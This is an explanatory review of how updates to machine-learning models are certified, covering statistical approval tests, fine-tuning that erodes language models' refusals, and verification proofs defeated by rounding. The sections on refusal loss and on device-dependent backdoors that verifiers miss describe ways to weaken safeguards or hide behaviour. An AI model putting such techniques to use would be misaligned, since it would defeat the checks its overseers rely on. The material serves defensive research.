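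Both budget policies were slower to approve good updates, though. With growing training data, sensitivity averaged 82.5% over the whole period under either one, compared with 84.0% under the policy that tests updates against the latest version and 92.2% when every update was approved. Patients examined while a better version waits for approval are assessed with the worse one. Feng, Emerson and Simon conclude that an automatic policy cannot control errors indefinitely and also approve good updates quickly. They suggest that experts review the model thoroughly every few years and leave only the updates in between to the policy.

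### Limiting the share of bad updates

More recent work often concerns AI agents that revise their own prompts, memory and tools. These agents can propose updates much faster than a medical company, but the same statistics apply. Several methods measure evidence with an e-value, which works like the money held by a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that the update is acceptable. Each test case multiplies the gambler's money by a factor above 1 if it favours the update and below 1 if it does not. If the update is unacceptable, the bets are at best fair, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. A maker can therefore check the total after every case and accept the update as soon as it reaches 20.

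*PACE* (2026) applies such a test to one proposal at a time. In an experiment with 20 to 80 test cases, it accepted the one real improvement and no false ones. A rule that accepted every apparent gain was wrong about 33% to 53% of the updates it accepted.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) extends this to a series of updates. Its method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted updates that lose more than the margin. With a limit of 10% split evenly over ten planned rounds, TRUST tests the first proposal at level 0.01, so the stake has to reach 100. If that proposal passes, TRUST tests the second at 0.02, and the stake has to reach only 50, because one more bad update would now be a smaller share of the accepted updates. A language model may shift the budget towards promising proposals without affecting the guarantee, because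 it has to do so before seeing the new test results.

In tests on question answering and programming, a rule that accepted every update showing a gain did poorly: an average of 45.59% of the updates it accepted made the agent worse. With TRUST the figure was 2.78%. The largest drop from an earlier peak was about 5 points under the first rule and 0.05 under TRUST. However, the guarantee limits the share of accepted updates that are bad, so it permits more bad updates as the number of good ones grows. That is reasonable for an agent that answers questions, but less so for a system where one bad release can kill someone.

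### When the population changes

Both budget policies of Feng, Emerson and Simon assume a constant population, because they use past patients to predict how a version will do on future ones. In their simulations, suitable tests still controlled the errors when the population changed but the ranking of the versions didn't. In a harsher scenario, the ranking changed repeatedly. Keeping the first version then gave a final sensitivity of 77.3%, while limiting the bad approval count gave 63.3%, because the policy approved updates that had looked good only at the time of the test.

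*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) drops the assumption of a constant population and assumes instead that no candidate model's average loss rises or falls by more than a known amount V between the recent past and the present. The system may also abstain for a fixed penalty δ, for example by referring the patient to a doctor.

The L2A method runs several approval strategies side by side, from always abstaining to approving everything. After each batch of labelled cases, it multiplies each strategy's weight by exp(−λ · loss), where λ sets the learning speed. With λ = 1.6, two strategies that start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 0.3 end the first round with weights of 58% and 42%. The deployed system mixes the models that the strategies select and abstains at the rate they jointly determine.

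L2A keeps the expected loss, averaged over the whole period, to at most δ + ε. This holds even if the population changes in response to the approvals, as when doctors begin to rely on the model. But the bound doesn't limit the loss in any one month, and it may be loose. In the simulations ε was 0.6δ, so the average loss could be up to 1.6 times the loss from never using a model. The bound fails if the population changes faster than V, and it is of little use where abstaining is dangerous, as for a car in the middle of a junction.

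On ten years of intensive-care records, L2A kept the average loss in predicting deaths at about 0.08, while the loss of the unchanged first model rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every quarterly update gave the lowest loss, 0.075, but nobody could have known this in advance. The dates in the records had been randomly shifted for privacy, which probably smoothed out some of the drift.

In *Safe and Practical Machine Learning*, Giguere (2021) builds the expected change into the test of a single model. The algorithms train a candidate on one part of the data, test it on another, and return "no solution found" if it fails. Suppose a model errs on 2% of one group and 10% of another, and the second group's share may be anywhere from 10% to 30% after release. The error rate could then be as high as 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%, so the test must use that figure rather than the 2.8% for a share of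 10%. In experiments on student data with fairness requirements, the guarantees held after such shifts, even deliberately harmful ones, while those of standard algorithms of this type did not. However, the models were less accurate and the algorithms needed more data. The calculation assumes that only the groups' shares change. Giguere also gives algorithms for more general shifts, which need a limit on how far the new population can differ from the old.

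A maker who can simulate the conditions of use can rely on a list of scenarios instead of a constant population. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) study an AI system that decides whether a generic drug is equivalent to the original. For each update, they freeze the system, simulate new studies of non-equivalent drugs, and release the updated system only if an upper limit on its rate of false approvals is low enough in every scenario. Update number r receives a share 6/(π²r²) of the error budget. The shares add up to at most 1 however many updates follow, so the probability of ever releasing a bad version stays below a chosen limit, here 0.5%.

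With a target of 5%, the rate of false approvals was as high as 9.8% without validation and at most 4.5% with it. The final versions had 82% of the statistical power that an ideal selection of updates would have achieved. The required number of simulated studies grows only with the logarithm of r, so the tenth update needs about 1.7 times as many as the first. This indefinite control seemed impractical for medical software, but it is feasible here because a simulator can produce fresh data on demand. The guarantee covers only the listed scenarios. In a few other scenarios, where patients dropped out for reasons related to their results, the false approval rate reached 5.8%.

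### Reusing one test set

Real cases are expensive, so makers are tempted to test every update on the same ones. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) describes a team that made 50 comparisons on 200 cases and chose the winning model, which scored 92% on those cases but 86% on 200 cases the team had not used. Luck alone could explain the difference, because if the true accuracy is 86%, scores on 200 cases have a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the best of 50 equally good models will typically score 5 or 6 points too high.

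Adaptation makes this worse, because the maker learns something about the test cases from each result. In the extreme example that Sun, Zeng and Wang describe, a version passes every time because it has memorised the right decision for every stored case, but it is wrong on everything else.

The simplest remedy is to test each update on a new sample. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires the maker to freeze a version before collecting the cases used to test it, and divides the error budget among versions and measures.

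If new samples are not available, the developer can limit what the test reveals. In the method from *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), the developer learns only whether each update passed. The possible sequences of pass/fail results form a tree, and each path leads to a particular next proposal. Controlling the error over the whole tree therefore controls it however the developer responds to the results.

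*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea in a method called REUSE, which accepts only updates it can show to be improvements. Its total error budget has to cover every possible history of acceptances and rejections. By round 20, with three earlier acceptances and one proposal per round, there are 969 such histories. Suppose the test set has 10,000 cases, the versions disagree on 4% of them, and the total error budget is 5%. The smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect is then about 0.6 points in the first round and 1.25 in the twentieth. In trials of 200 rounds on a forest-classification task, up to 20.7% of the updates that other methods accepted were false improvements, while REUSE accepted none. Its final models were within 0.04 points of the best.

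REUSE requires that developers see no scores or individual errors, which makes it hard to investigate why an update failed. It also assumes that the test cases still represent the population. A hospital that replaces its scanner needs new test cases, even if it has guarded the old ones carefully.

### Late labels and labels that the model changes

All these tests need correct labels, which may arrive long after the predictions, and drift monitors face the same delay. Feng, Emerson and Simon mention a blood test for cancer whose evaluation counts any diagnosis within 30 months. A maker who proposed monthly updates would have 30 waiting by the time the first group of patients had complete labels. The evaluation would then describe patients from two and a half years earlier.

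Using the model can also change the labels. Suppose it correctly warns that a patient is likely to have a heart attack, and the doctor prevents the attack. The record then shows no heart attack, so the warning looks like a false alarm. A new version that gives no warning for such patients would score better on these records but do worse in the clinic.

One solution is a hold-out group of patients whose doctors do not see the score. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) explains that these patients' outcomes show what happens under ordinary care, so developers can use them to retrain and evaluate the model. But these patients miss any benefit from the score, which is hard to justify if the model is already known to help.

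A randomised trial measures the benefit directly, and some data from an earlier trial can sometimes be reused. If the old and new versions make the same recommendation for a patient, the patient's outcome under the old version is also evidence about the new one. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) uses this to reduce the number of new patients. The method requires that the two trials have comparable patients, that doctors follow the recommendations, and that the same recommendation leads to the same treatment. Drift can make the patients less comparable, and growing trust or distrust in the model can change whether doctors follow its recommendations.

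No complete solution exists for systems that propose their own updates. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) corrects its test for the effect of accepted changes on later data, but the correction requires a known limit on that effect. Whether the error control holds when a system's own updates affect its later data is still an open question.

### When fresh data is the limit

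A better method can use test cases more efficiently, but it still needs enough of them. Zhang and colleagues tried to certify updates to a small digit classifier with an allowed loss of 3 points of accuracy on each digit and 35 to 37 test cases per digit. The test rejected every update in all five runs, including a series of updates that had raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%. With 36 cases, the test's allowance for chance was 41 points, so an update would have had to gain about 38 points on every digit to pass. An update with no observed loss would have needed about 6,700 cases per digit to pass.

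A more efficient test would reduce that number, but 36 cases are too few for any test. If two versions disagree on 4% of cases, a sample of 36 contains one or two disagreements on average, which is not enough to establish that the loss is below 3 points.

The flow of cases therefore limits how often a maker can update. A clinic that screens 500 people a week, one in a hundred of whom has a tumour, sees five tumours a week and needs more than four years to collect the 1,100 required earlier, so it cannot certify monthly updates on its own cases. It can pool data with other hospitals or save its changes for fewer, larger updates. It can also accept a wider margin, but only if doctors judge the extra missed tumours tolerable, since a shortage of test cases does not make a missed tumour less harmful.

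## What can be guaranteed when a language model is fine-tuned

Current verifiers are far from able to handle large language models, yet companies routinely update these models. A company that wants a medical or industrial assistant usually takes a general model and fine-tunes it on its own examples. Safety training has already taught the general model to refuse harmful requests, and the company needs to know whether the fine-tuned model will still refuse them.

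### How harmless training can weaken refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) found that fine-tuning could make a model answer requests it used to refuse, even when the new training data contained nothing harmful.

The effect persists in newer models. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on everyday instructions, once by changing all the weights and once with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, their version of LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered.

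| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Qwen, all weights | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

Extra safety training before fine-tuning didn't stop Llama from answering harmful requests afterward. After training on 10,000 additional examples of refusals, it answered none of the harmful requests, but fine-tuning on 100 everyday instructions then raised the share it answered to 59.6%. Selecting the 100 instructions that conflicted least with the safety training still left that share between 53% and 71%.

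Medical data can have the same effect. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (*RefusalGuard*, 2026) fine-tuned the same Llama model with LoRA on medical exam questions. The model then refused only 62% to 67% of harmful requests, depending on the test set.

Other experiments mostly found no such loss. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune four models on several harmless data sets. Safety generally worsened in the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they had started, and only the smallest model, with one billion parameters, became less safe on average. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model refused 82% of harmful requests before harmless fine-tuning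 with LoRA and 95% after it.

Training settings probably explain part of the disagreement. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned all of Llama's weights on 5,000 examples, its score on a four-choice knowledge test fell from 69% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. No maker would release that model, so its loss of refusals matters little in practice. Qwen is more worrying because, after fine-tuning on 100 examples, it lost less than five points on the same test but answered 63.6% of harmful requests. A maker who tested only its general knowledge could easily have released it.

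The lost refusals are also easy to restore once the model's maker notices the loss. Guo and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model still represented the reasons to refuse, but its last layers no longer turned them into a refusal. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the share of harmful requests answered back to zero after the 100-example update, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example update.

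### Why the methods for small networks do not carry over

An 8-billion-parameter language model has more than 100,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition, and its interval bounds would loosen across dozens of layers.

A language model's outputs are a further obstacle. A classifier picks one of a few labels, but a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. If the limits allow two possible first tokens, the verifier has to follow both, and the number of cases can double again at every later token.

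Even with unlimited computing power, the maker would need a formula that separates harmful text from harmless text, and researchers have not agreed on one. They usually use another model to judge the answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues show how unreliable this can be. Some of their models, fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice questions, replied to unsafe questions with a single letter. The judge labeled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter doesn't help anyone do harm. Conclusions about the effect of fine-tuning also changed with the set of questions and the choice of judge. A proof that an assistant always satisfies such a judge would reflect the judge's mistakes.

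Proofs are possible for smaller parts of the problem, such as a classifier that uses a language model's frozen embeddings. Recent theorems about the whole model cover only whether it keeps a particular preference at a particular point in a text.

### Bounding the chance of forgetting a fact

*When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (Su and Zhang, 2026) estimates how likely a fine-tuning run is to make a model forget a given fact. The outcome is random because the training examples are shuffled, and different orders lead to different final weights. In each experiment, Su and Zhang protect 64 facts, each a question with four candidate answers. Before the runs they want to predict, they make the following calculation.

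1. **Measure the margin.** This is the logarithm of the right answer's probability minus that of its strongest rival. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the margin is ln 3, or about 1.1. The model has forgotten the fact if the margin is below zero at any of the checks, which take place every ten steps.
2. **Do a reference run.** Fine-tune the model once and record the margin at each check. Set aside any fact that the model forgets in this run.
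3. **Probe the run.** Repeat it with the same order of examples, but push the weights slightly in a chosen direction at one step, and then again in the opposite direction. The difference between the two resulting margins, divided by the distance between the two pushes, is a response coefficient. If pushes of +0.02 and −0.02 lead to margins of 0.83 and 0.81, the coefficient is 0.02/0.04 = 0.5. Su and Zhang use eight directions and several starting steps.
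4. **Find the distance a.** This is the lowest margin in the reference run minus 0.01, a small safety allowance.
5. **Find the change R.** A push may affect the margin at step 20 differently from the margin at step 40. The calculation uses the coefficients for the end of the run throughout, and R limits the error that this can cause at any check.

If R is less than a, then

chance of forgetting ≤ exp(−(a − R)² / (2(V + c(a − R)/3))).

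Here c is the most that one training step's randomness can move the margin, and V is an upper limit on the total variance of these movements, estimated from the probes. Training has to cap each gradient's size, or c would have no limit. The formula comes from Freedman's inequality, which limits the chance that a sum of random steps, each zero on average, ever drifts far in one direction.

If a = 0.5, R = 0.2, V = 0.01 and c = 0.04, then a − R is 0.3 and the bound is exp(−0.09/0.028), or about 4%. Su and Zhang certify a fact when its bound is below 5%, so this fact qualifies. A simplified version of the bound sets R to zero and gives 0.06%. It would still give 0.06% if R were 0.6, but the complete bound would give no certificate.

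### How well the bound held

Su and Zhang tested the bounds on models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters in 112 conditions, each a combination of model, type of facts, learning rate and random seed. For nearly all conditions, they did 32 further runs with the examples in new orders. They counted a bound as failing in a condition if the model forgot at least one certified fact significantly more often than the bound allowed. The Azuma bound in the table also sets R to zero, but it uses the worst case instead of the estimated variance.

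| Bound | Facts certified | Conditions with a failure | Times a model forgot a certified fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | 81.0% | 14 | 344 in 118,928 |
| Azuma | 17.3% | 0 | 0 in 24,688 |
| Complete | 23.8% | 0 | 0 in 34,256 |

The simplified bound failed on 34 facts, all with R ≥ a. Their margins typically varied between runs about 15 times as much as the probes had predicted. Most other facts with R ≥ a survived every run, so the complete bound excludes many certificates that would have been correct.

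The theorem covers a linear approximation of the language model, in which the margin changes in proportion to the size of the push. The approximation is accurate for small pushes, with a correlation of at least 0.97 between predicted and measured changes at the lowest learning rate. But in the smallest model, the randomness of an ordinary 40-step run moves the weights about ten times as far as the largest push tested, and forgetting a typical fact takes a movement about 18 times as large. Su and Zhang also prove that local measurements can't determine what happens at such distances, because two systems can behave identically near the starting point and still differ in how often they forget.

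One of the theorem's assumptions failed for 59% of the facts with R < a, where the margin varied more than V allows. The complete bound still held because almost all the facts it certified were far from the boundary. Its success on real models is therefore an empirical finding that the theorem does not guarantee.

The evidence for that finding is fairly good. The test in a single condition is weak, since a fact with a bound of 5% counts as a failure only if the model forgets it in at least 8 of 32 runs. The pooled count is more convincing, because the complete bound allowed about 131 cases of forgetting and none occurred. Su and Zhang noticed the role of R only after seeing some of the results, so they tested 43 further conditions with criteria fixed in advance, and the complete bound held in all of them. However, the simplified bound failed on only three facts in these conditions, which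 is too few to confirm that failures always occur where R ≥ a.

The failure of an earlier rule shows why new conditions matter. The rule was used to decide whether to trust the simplified bound for a whole condition, and it worked in all the previous conditions but failed in 6 of 71 new ones.

The method's practical use is limited. Its probes take as much computation as about 38 fine-tuning runs of 40 steps. A maker who plans to release only one model can finish the run and test the model on the 64 questions. The bound is more useful to a supplier who adapts the same model separately for many customers. For longer runs, though, even that supplier may need less computation to simulate the fine-tuning directly. Probing an 80-step run takes as much computation as 68 runs, whereas if a fact survives 59 trial runs, the supplier can state with 95% confidence that the chance of forgetting it is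 below 5%.

Longer updates are a bigger problem because the number of training steps needed for probing grows with the square of the number of steps in the update. The 5,000-example updates of Guo and colleagues took 1,250 steps, so probing one of them would take about 1,000 times as many training steps as probing a 40-step run. The tests also used plain stochastic gradient descent. Under Adam, a more common optimiser for language models, the responses stopped being proportional to the pushes after about ten steps.

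Su and Zhang protected facts, not refusals. Guo and colleagues measure a similar margin for refusals, which is how far words that begin a refusal lead words that begin a compliant answer. One could try the same calculation on this margin, but a model can begin with "I'm sorry" and then comply, so a bound for the first word would not cover the whole answer.

### Retaining answers to a set of prompts

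*Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves a certificate for a whole set of prompts at once. The method inserts a pause token between reasoning steps in the training texts but doesn't train the model to predict it. The model then learns each next step from a slightly altered context, which should disturb its behaviour on ordinary text less.

If fine-tuning moves no score by more than δ, then by the same reasoning as in the earlier certificate against negative flips,

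share of prompts that keep their preferred token ≥ share whose lead was more than 2δ.

Let δ be the certified limit for ordinary fine-tuning. With pauses, the limit is βδ, where β depends on how much the altered contexts overlap with the protected prompts and how much extra training the pauses require. Suppose δ = 1 and β = 0.5. If 70% of the prompts had a lead above 2 and 90% had a lead above 1, the certificate guarantees 70% retention without pauses and 90% with them.

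This guarantee also assumes that the model responds linearly to changes in its weights. The theorem doesn't show that β is below 1 for any particular model, and a higher guaranteed minimum doesn't prove that the model retains more. The guarantee covers only the next token. To preserve an answer of 100 tokens, the maker would have to protect the prompt and each of the 99 partial answers that follow it.

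In tests on mathematics, code and general knowledge, the method usually did better than ordinary fine-tuning, but the difference in retention was small. After mathematics training with the method, a 1.7-billion-parameter model still correctly answered 90.0% of the mathematics questions it had got right before, compared with 89.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. These tests did not measure refusals.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) point out in *Beyond Average Safety* that a limit on the average loss over safety examples can hide serious regressions. Suppose the loss on 95 of 100 safe replies stays the same and rises by 1.5 on the other five, which makes each of those five about 4.5 times less likely. The average rises by only 0.075, so a limit of 0.1 on the average increase would accept the update. They instead require that the loss rise by more than τ on at most a share α of the examples.

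A count of violations changes abruptly, so training uses a smooth substitute that is never smaller than the count. With the paper's settings, τ = 0.1 and α = 5%, an example contributes ten times the rise in its loss, or nothing if the loss falls. Every violation, meaning a rise of more than 0.1, contributes more than 1, so keeping the average contribution at or below 0.05 ensures that at most 5% of the examples are violations. At each step, the method follows the ordinary training direction if that direction meets this limit, and otherwise takes the nearest direction that does.

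A model that starts within the limit stays within it if training is continuous and the gradients are exact. Real training takes finite steps and estimates the gradients from small batches, and Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that the resulting noise can push the model past the limit. The maker can check the finished model on every stored example, but this only shows how likely the model is to produce the stored replies, not what it will write in response to a new request.

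### Protections without a certificate

Several methods reduce the loss of refusals without proving a limit on it. The simplest is LoRA, but its results depend on the length of training. In the first table, it appeared to protect Llama completely after 100 examples, but after 5,000 the model answered 44.8% of harmful requests. Guo and colleagues also tried adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. It helped less, reducing the share of harmful requests Llama answered from 75.4% to 63.3% after 100 examples and from 71.2% to 68.5% after 5,000.

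RefusalGuard, the method of Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns small edits to its internal values. Some directions among these values are associated with refusing, and training penalizes each edit in proportion to the squared length of its component along them. After training on medical questions, the model refused about 95% to 96% of harmful requests and answered 77.5% of medical questions correctly, compared with 62% to 67% and 79.2% under LoRA. That is a good trade-off for a medical assistant. But, as with elastic weight consolidation, the penalty sets no upper limit on the damage. Edits in other directions could also reduce refusals through their effects on later layers.

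Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe SafeLoRA, which treats the difference between a model's weights before and after its original instruction and safety training as the part that matters for safety. If a finished LoRA update departs too far from this part, SafeLoRA projects the update onto it. Unlike a certified safe region, this part comes with no proof of safety. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that a related method, SaLoRA, raised the refusal rate of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 82% to 99%, compared with 95% for ordinary LoRA.

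These methods are worth using, but a maker has to test each updated model as if it had no protection.

### What a maker can truthfully state

The maker of a medical assistant can't assume that medical training makes a model safer or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Each model controlled a simulated hospital robot and received 270 harmful instructions. Seven of the medical models had fewer violations than their counterparts, and the overall difference was not significant.

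The maker can state exactly how a model responds to a fixed list of requests. For example, it can state that the released version refuses all 2,000 requests on the list when run with stated settings that always produce the same output for the same request. This does not guarantee that the model will refuse a request with different wording.

For other requests, the maker can give a statistical limit. If a judge flags 20 of the answers to 2,000 fresh requests as harmful, the maker can use Hoeffding's inequality to state with 99% confidence that the judge would flag at most 4.4% of answers to requests from the same source. If the judge detects at least 80% of harmful answers, at most 5.5% of answers are harmful. People have to check the 80% by reading a sample of answers, including ones that the judge passed. The limit doesn't apply to users who deliberately search for requests that succeed.

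A maker who uses Su and Zhang's complete bound can report it as a forecast for particular facts, along with the model, optimiser and number of steps. It would be false to call the bound a proof about the language model, or to claim that the update provably preserved the model's safety training when the only evidence is a penalty, a projection or a good test result.

A real proof is easier to obtain for a separate program that checks the assistant's commands. The simulated hospital robot has only 11 skills, so engineers could write a rule that blocks every command to touch a life-support machine and prove that the program enforces it. Like the earlier proof of a car's braking rule, this one would still hold after any update to the model, provided the robot identifies the machine correctly and can act only through the checked commands. But such a rule can't prevent harm from inaction, because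 the program has no command to block if someone tells the robot to ignore an emergency alarm and it obeys.

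## Checking that the deployed model is the one that was proved

A proof applies to a mathematical function with fixed weights and a stated set of inputs. The model deployed in a car or hospital has rounded weights, runs through a software library on a particular chip, and takes inputs that other programs have prepared, so even a correct proof may not cover it. Updates make this more likely because makers often change the file format, the library or the chip along with the weights.

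### Rounding and the order of additions

Most verifiers treat numbers as exact reals, but a chip keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after every operation. The 16-bit format holds about three significant decimal digits, the common 32-bit format about seven, and the 64-bit format about 16.

Suppose an alarm adds three contributions, 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004, and sounds if the total is above 1. The exact total is 1.008, so a verifier can prove that the alarm sounds. On a device that keeps three digits, the result depends on the order:

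- Adding from left to right gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00. Adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again, and the alarm stays silent.
- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008. Then 1.00 + 0.008 = 1.008 rounds to 1.01, and the alarm sounds.

Different chips and libraries add numbers in different orders, and the order can change with the number of inputs processed together. Each order can round differently, so the same model file can give different answers on two devices.

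A standard limit on the error holds for every order. If rounding changes each result by at most a fraction u, the error in a sum of n numbers is at most about

(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|).

With three digits, u is 0.005, so the limit here is 2 × 0.005 × 1.008, or about 0.010. The total exceeds the threshold by only 0.008, too little to guarantee that the alarm sounds. An exact total of 1.02 would be enough. Large numbers can cause a large error even when they cancel, because the limit depends on their sizes and not on their total.

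### Verified networks that failed

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested whether rounding can invalidate real proofs. They trained one small network on digits and one on photographs, and chose images that a complete verifier had certified as safe against any small alteration. They dimmed each image until the verifier could only just prove it safe, and found the permitted alteration that brought the network closest to a mistake. Then they randomly changed the pixel values by about two ten-millionths, looking for a change that made rounding cause the mistake.

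Testing 32 images from each of two collections with five ways of computing the same convolution gave 320 cases. In 82 of them, the network made a misclassification that the verifier had ruled out. Of those 82, 32 came from a fast method for graphics processors that is known to round less accurately.

These images were deliberately close to the boundary, so 82 in 320 is not a failure rate for ordinary use. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) also tested ordinary images. On three normally trained networks, rounding broke certificates only for alterations of at most about two millionths. At the sizes people usually certify, 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no certified test image that the network got wrong after a permitted alteration. Rounding alone is therefore unlikely to harm a network that an honest maker has trained in the usual way.

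An attacker who can choose the weights is a more serious threat, for example when an update comes from an outside supplier. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a certifier whose code is proved correct, but the proof assumes that the network itself runs in exact arithmetic. Murray tested this certifier on a digit classifier after adding a million to every value in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but 32-bit numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so the rounding errors become large. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found a permitted alteration that changed the answer. With a similar change to a photograph classifier, 370 certificates (7.9%) failed.

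Szász and colleagues hid device-dependent backdoors in neural networks. One backdoor contains a neuron that computes 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216. The result is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, so the network can behave well in one format and badly in the other. Other backdoors detect the order of additions. Accuracy was 98.11% or 0.11%, depending on the environment, and in one set-up, processing ten images at a time instead of one was enough to switch between the two. Each of the ten verifier set-ups they tested missed at least two of the four kinds of backdoor.

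These backdoors spoil nearly every answer, so a maker can catch them by running ordinary test cases on the real device with the settings it will use. Those tests could miss a backdoor that also needs a particular input to activate.

### Including rounding in the proof

Murray's remedy is to require a larger lead for the right class. The certifier approves an input if

lead > L · ε + R,

where ε is the size of the permitted alteration, L limits how fast the lead can change in exact arithmetic, and R limits what rounding can do to it at any input within ε. Running the network once in 64-bit arithmetic before release gives measurements that make R smaller. The table shows the share of test images certified for 32-bit networks, in per cent.

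| Images | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Clothing | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Photographs | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The check takes milliseconds per image on a laptop. In 64-bit arithmetic, every certificate still held after accounting for rounding, but in 16-bit arithmetic the method certified nothing. The networks were fully connected, with at most twelve hidden layers. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the program that applies it.

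Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier's interval limits also cover the deployed network if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the device. This requires a device that always adds in the same order. *TAO* (2025), a method for checking computations done on someone else's hardware, notes that forcing identical results across graphics processors makes computation considerably slower and takes considerable engineering work. Whole numbers avoid the problem because their sums are exact in any order, provided no total exceeds the format's range. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and intermediate values to a coarse grid, so that rounding to the grid removes any error. Engineers then have to train a network that works well with these coarse values.

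General-purpose program verifiers can analyse the network's code directly, including its rounding, but they often fail even on small networks. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), one such tool, ESBMC, solved 162 of 912 problems, left the other 750 undecided, and gave no wrong answers. Another, CBMC, solved 371 but gave wrong answers on 121.

### Compression after the proof

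Makers often verify a network and then compress it to fit the device. Compression is an update, so the old proof does not automatically cover the compressed network. For example, the two-weight network with weights 1 and 2 must output at least 1.5 at x = 1. Rounding each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.7 gives 0.7 and 2.1, and the output falls to 1.47.

A safe region can cover compression in advance. Rounding to multiples of 0.3 moves each weight by at most 0.15, which is within the half-width of 0.177 computed earlier for this network. But the region covers only changes to weights. Many compression tools also round the values passed between layers or remove neurons, and the proof must then include those changes.

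Compressing the network first and then verifying the compressed version is usually simpler. The maker has to repeat the proof for each format it ships, but can save time by reusing the old case splits. The verifier must still allow for the device's rounding. Murray's result for 16-bit arithmetic shows that a maker who verifies a 32-bit network but ships a 16-bit version may be unable to recover any of the guarantee.

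### Inputs and layers outside the proof

Changing the software that prepares the inputs can invalidate a guarantee even if the network is unchanged. Suppose the two-weight network receives a distance in centimetres divided by 100, so an object one metre away gives x = 1 and an output of 2. If a new sensor driver reports inches, the same object gives x = 0.394 and an output of 0.79. The proof for x = 1 is still correct, but the network no longer receives x = 1 when an object is one metre away.

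Engineers can reduce this risk by including the preparation steps in the verified network. Scaling and cropping are linear, so they can form an extra first layer. Some networks in the 2026 verification competition already include such components. According to Ladner and colleagues, one set of control problems combines the safety network, the controller and the equations of motion into a single network for the verifier.

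Other steps, such as decoding an image file, are ordinary software. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI systems to make proofs about such software much more common, and explains that it doesn't matter if they propose a faulty proof, because a small proof checker rejects it and the system has to try again. These proofs can make the code around a network more reliable, but they don't cover the network's learned behaviour.

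A proof may also cover only the last layers, as it did for the one-tenth-scale car. In the competition's text benchmark, the verifier examines only a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, which reads a language model's 30-number embedding of each sentence. The benchmark's designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box that contains the embeddings of those rewordings. The best programs proved that the classifier gives the right answer throughout 418 of 1,080 such boxes and found wrong answers in each of the other 662. The proof for a box covers a new rewording only if the rewording's embedding falls inside that box. If the maker updates the language model, the embeddings of the same sentences may fall outside their boxes, even though the classifier and its proof have not changed.

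### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers are complicated programs and contain bugs. If a verifier wrongly reports that a network violates a requirement, anyone can easily expose the error by running the network on the supposed counterexample. A false proof is harder to notice, because there may be no known counterexample to check it against.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test verifiers on networks with known, hidden violations. They trained each network to misclassify a few chosen inputs and resist attacks everywhere else, then kept only the violations that strong attack programs failed to find. This left 206 violations across 26 networks. Three well-known verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou, wrongly certified some of these networks as safe.

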